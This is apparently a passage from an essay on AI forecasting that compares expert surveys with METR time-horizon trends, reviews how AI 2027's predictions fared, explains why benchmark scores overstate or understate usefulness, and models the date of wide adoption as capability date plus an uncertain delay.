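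The pattern appeared again in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, experts predicted how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

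The median expert in that survey didn't expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Starting from the Mythos result, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours between September 2026 and early 2027 if it doubles as fast as METR found for the 50% horizon. These forecasts are years apart, but METR might struggle to show which is right. If the ratio between the two horizons stays the same as for Mythos, an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 41 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

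Trend-based forecasts can also overestimate the pace of change. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) combined extrapolation with expert judgement to describe AI development month by month. Their own organisation, the AI Futures Project, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the SWE-bench Verified score had reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

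The graders got 65% by averaging the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The score for time horizons varies even more, depending on the baseline. Progress was 104% as fast as in a central run of the forecast's model, but only 66% as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error.

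The estimate of how much AI speeds up software research scored low for another reason. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter, that this was mostly because the group had revised its view of how useful AI was at the start, rather than how quickly it had improved. But by November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If METR is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

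Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers entirely in 2027. Previously, their most bullish member gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group's forecasts had moved later during 2025, but in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his central date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but shifts this large suggest that each of these dates is quite uncertain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi responds to the same METR estimate and still gives AI less than a 50% chance of being able to replace a company's researchers entirely in 2027.

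Forecasts about the AI market may be harder than forecasts about models. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fade.

No one has scored historical comparisons and trend extrapolation on the same set of AI questions, so we can't say which forecasts better overall. But for benchmark scores about a year ahead, extending a recent trend has a much better record than assuming progress will slow. The history of factories doesn't provide a numerical forecast of these scores to compare.

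### Why a high score may not make a model useful

Henry Adams, the historian who extrapolated from coal, later applied his law of acceleration to "Thought", as Fisher and Severini describe, although he had measured only coal. A forecaster who infers economic effects from benchmark scores is similarly predicting something the scores don't measure, though benchmarks are more closely related to economic effects than coal is to thought.

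Inferring effects on real work from benchmark scores is risky, partly because benchmark tasks are tidy. By the end of 2025, AI scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, above the human baseline of 1. Yet companies still employed researchers, whose work involves huge bodies of existing code and many tasks at once, often without quick feedback. The time horizon also varies with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tasks. On typical internal work at AI companies, it seems to be only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. A model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on the internal work.

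Unsupervised work also requires an AI to succeed far more than half the time. The Mythos figures of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% are enough to calculate b in METR's curve, which comes to about 0.84. The curve then gives these horizons:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last two rows extend the curve well beyond the rates METR reports, so they are rough. They still show how a model can be impressive on long projects but unsuitable for unsupervised office work. If a person can easily check the result, the 50% horizon may be more relevant.

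People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each of 246 tasks completed by 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and the developers knew their own code unusually well, so the slowdown is no guide to today's tools. But their misjudgement is a reason to be cautious about surveys of AI users, which are the basis for many claims about AI's usefulness.

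AI forecasters recognise these problems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, which reflects AI's usefulness more directly but is much harder to measure.

Benchmarks can also understate AI's usefulness, because customers can find valuable uses for a model that fails many tests. In the 2025 survey, forecasters who predicted benchmark scores fairly well still underestimated revenue by almost half.

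### Adding a delay to a date

Measured trends mainly help forecast when AI will be able to do something, while historical comparisons mainly help forecast how long people will then take to use it widely. Surveys of AI researchers suggest how long the gap between capability and widespread use might be. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median researcher in a 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but didn't expect full automation of labour until 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is probably due to how the questions were worded, since rewording a single definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

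A forecaster interested in society's response can combine the methods with a simple sum:

date of wide use = date of capability + delay

Both inputs are uncertain. If they are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the spread of the total is:

W = √(W_c² + W_d²)

where W_c and W_d are the widths of the ranges that hold the middle half of the possibilities for the capability date and the delay.

The table takes one capability forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its median expert expects AI that can beat very good professionals at almost all non-physical work in 2050, with a middle range of 2039 to 2065. The other capability date is 2028, with a range of 2027 to 2030, and is an assumption meant to resemble the views of the most bullish forecasters. Both delays are also assumptions. The long delay is 15 years with a middle range 15 years wide, similar to the figure from extending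 the pattern of past delays. The short delay is four years with a range four years wide, and applies if AI does much of the work of adoption.

| Assumed capability date | Assumed delay | Central date for wide use | Width of middle range | Share of variance from capability date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15 years | 2065 | 30 years | 75% |
| 2050 | 4 years | 2054 | 26 years | 98% |
| 2028 | 15 years | 2043 | 15 years | 4% |
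| 2028 | 4 years | 2032 | 5 years | 36% |

The last column uses variance, the square of the spread, to show which input contributes more of the uncertainty. For someone who accepts the survey's dates, most of the uncertainty comes from the capability date. Halving its range would narrow the total range in the top row from 30 years to 20, while halving the range of the delay would narrow it only to 27. For someone who expects the capability in 2028 but a long delay, halving the delay range would cut the total from 15 years to about eight, while halving the capability range would change almost nothing.

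The survey's dates also apply only if the capability arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Including this condition lowers the chance of wide use by 2065 in the top row from 50% to about 40%. An average of expert opinion would also hide how much the experts differ. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

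The independence assumption is doubtful. If the capability arrives late, firms will have had years of practice with weaker tools, so the delay may be shorter. With a correlation of −0.5 between date and delay, the middle range in the top row narrows from 30 years to about 23. But slow adoption could reduce AI companies' revenue and so postpone the capability. A correlation of +0.5 widens the range to about 36 years. Adding the delay to the date also assumes that wide use begins after a single date, but firms adopt AI for some tasks long before it can do all of them.

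The estimate is still useful for deciding what to find out next. Someone in the third row, who expects very capable AI in 2028 and offices that are slow to adapt, would learn little from another record benchmark score and much more from finding out how many firms have finished reorganising around the models they already have, and how long it took.
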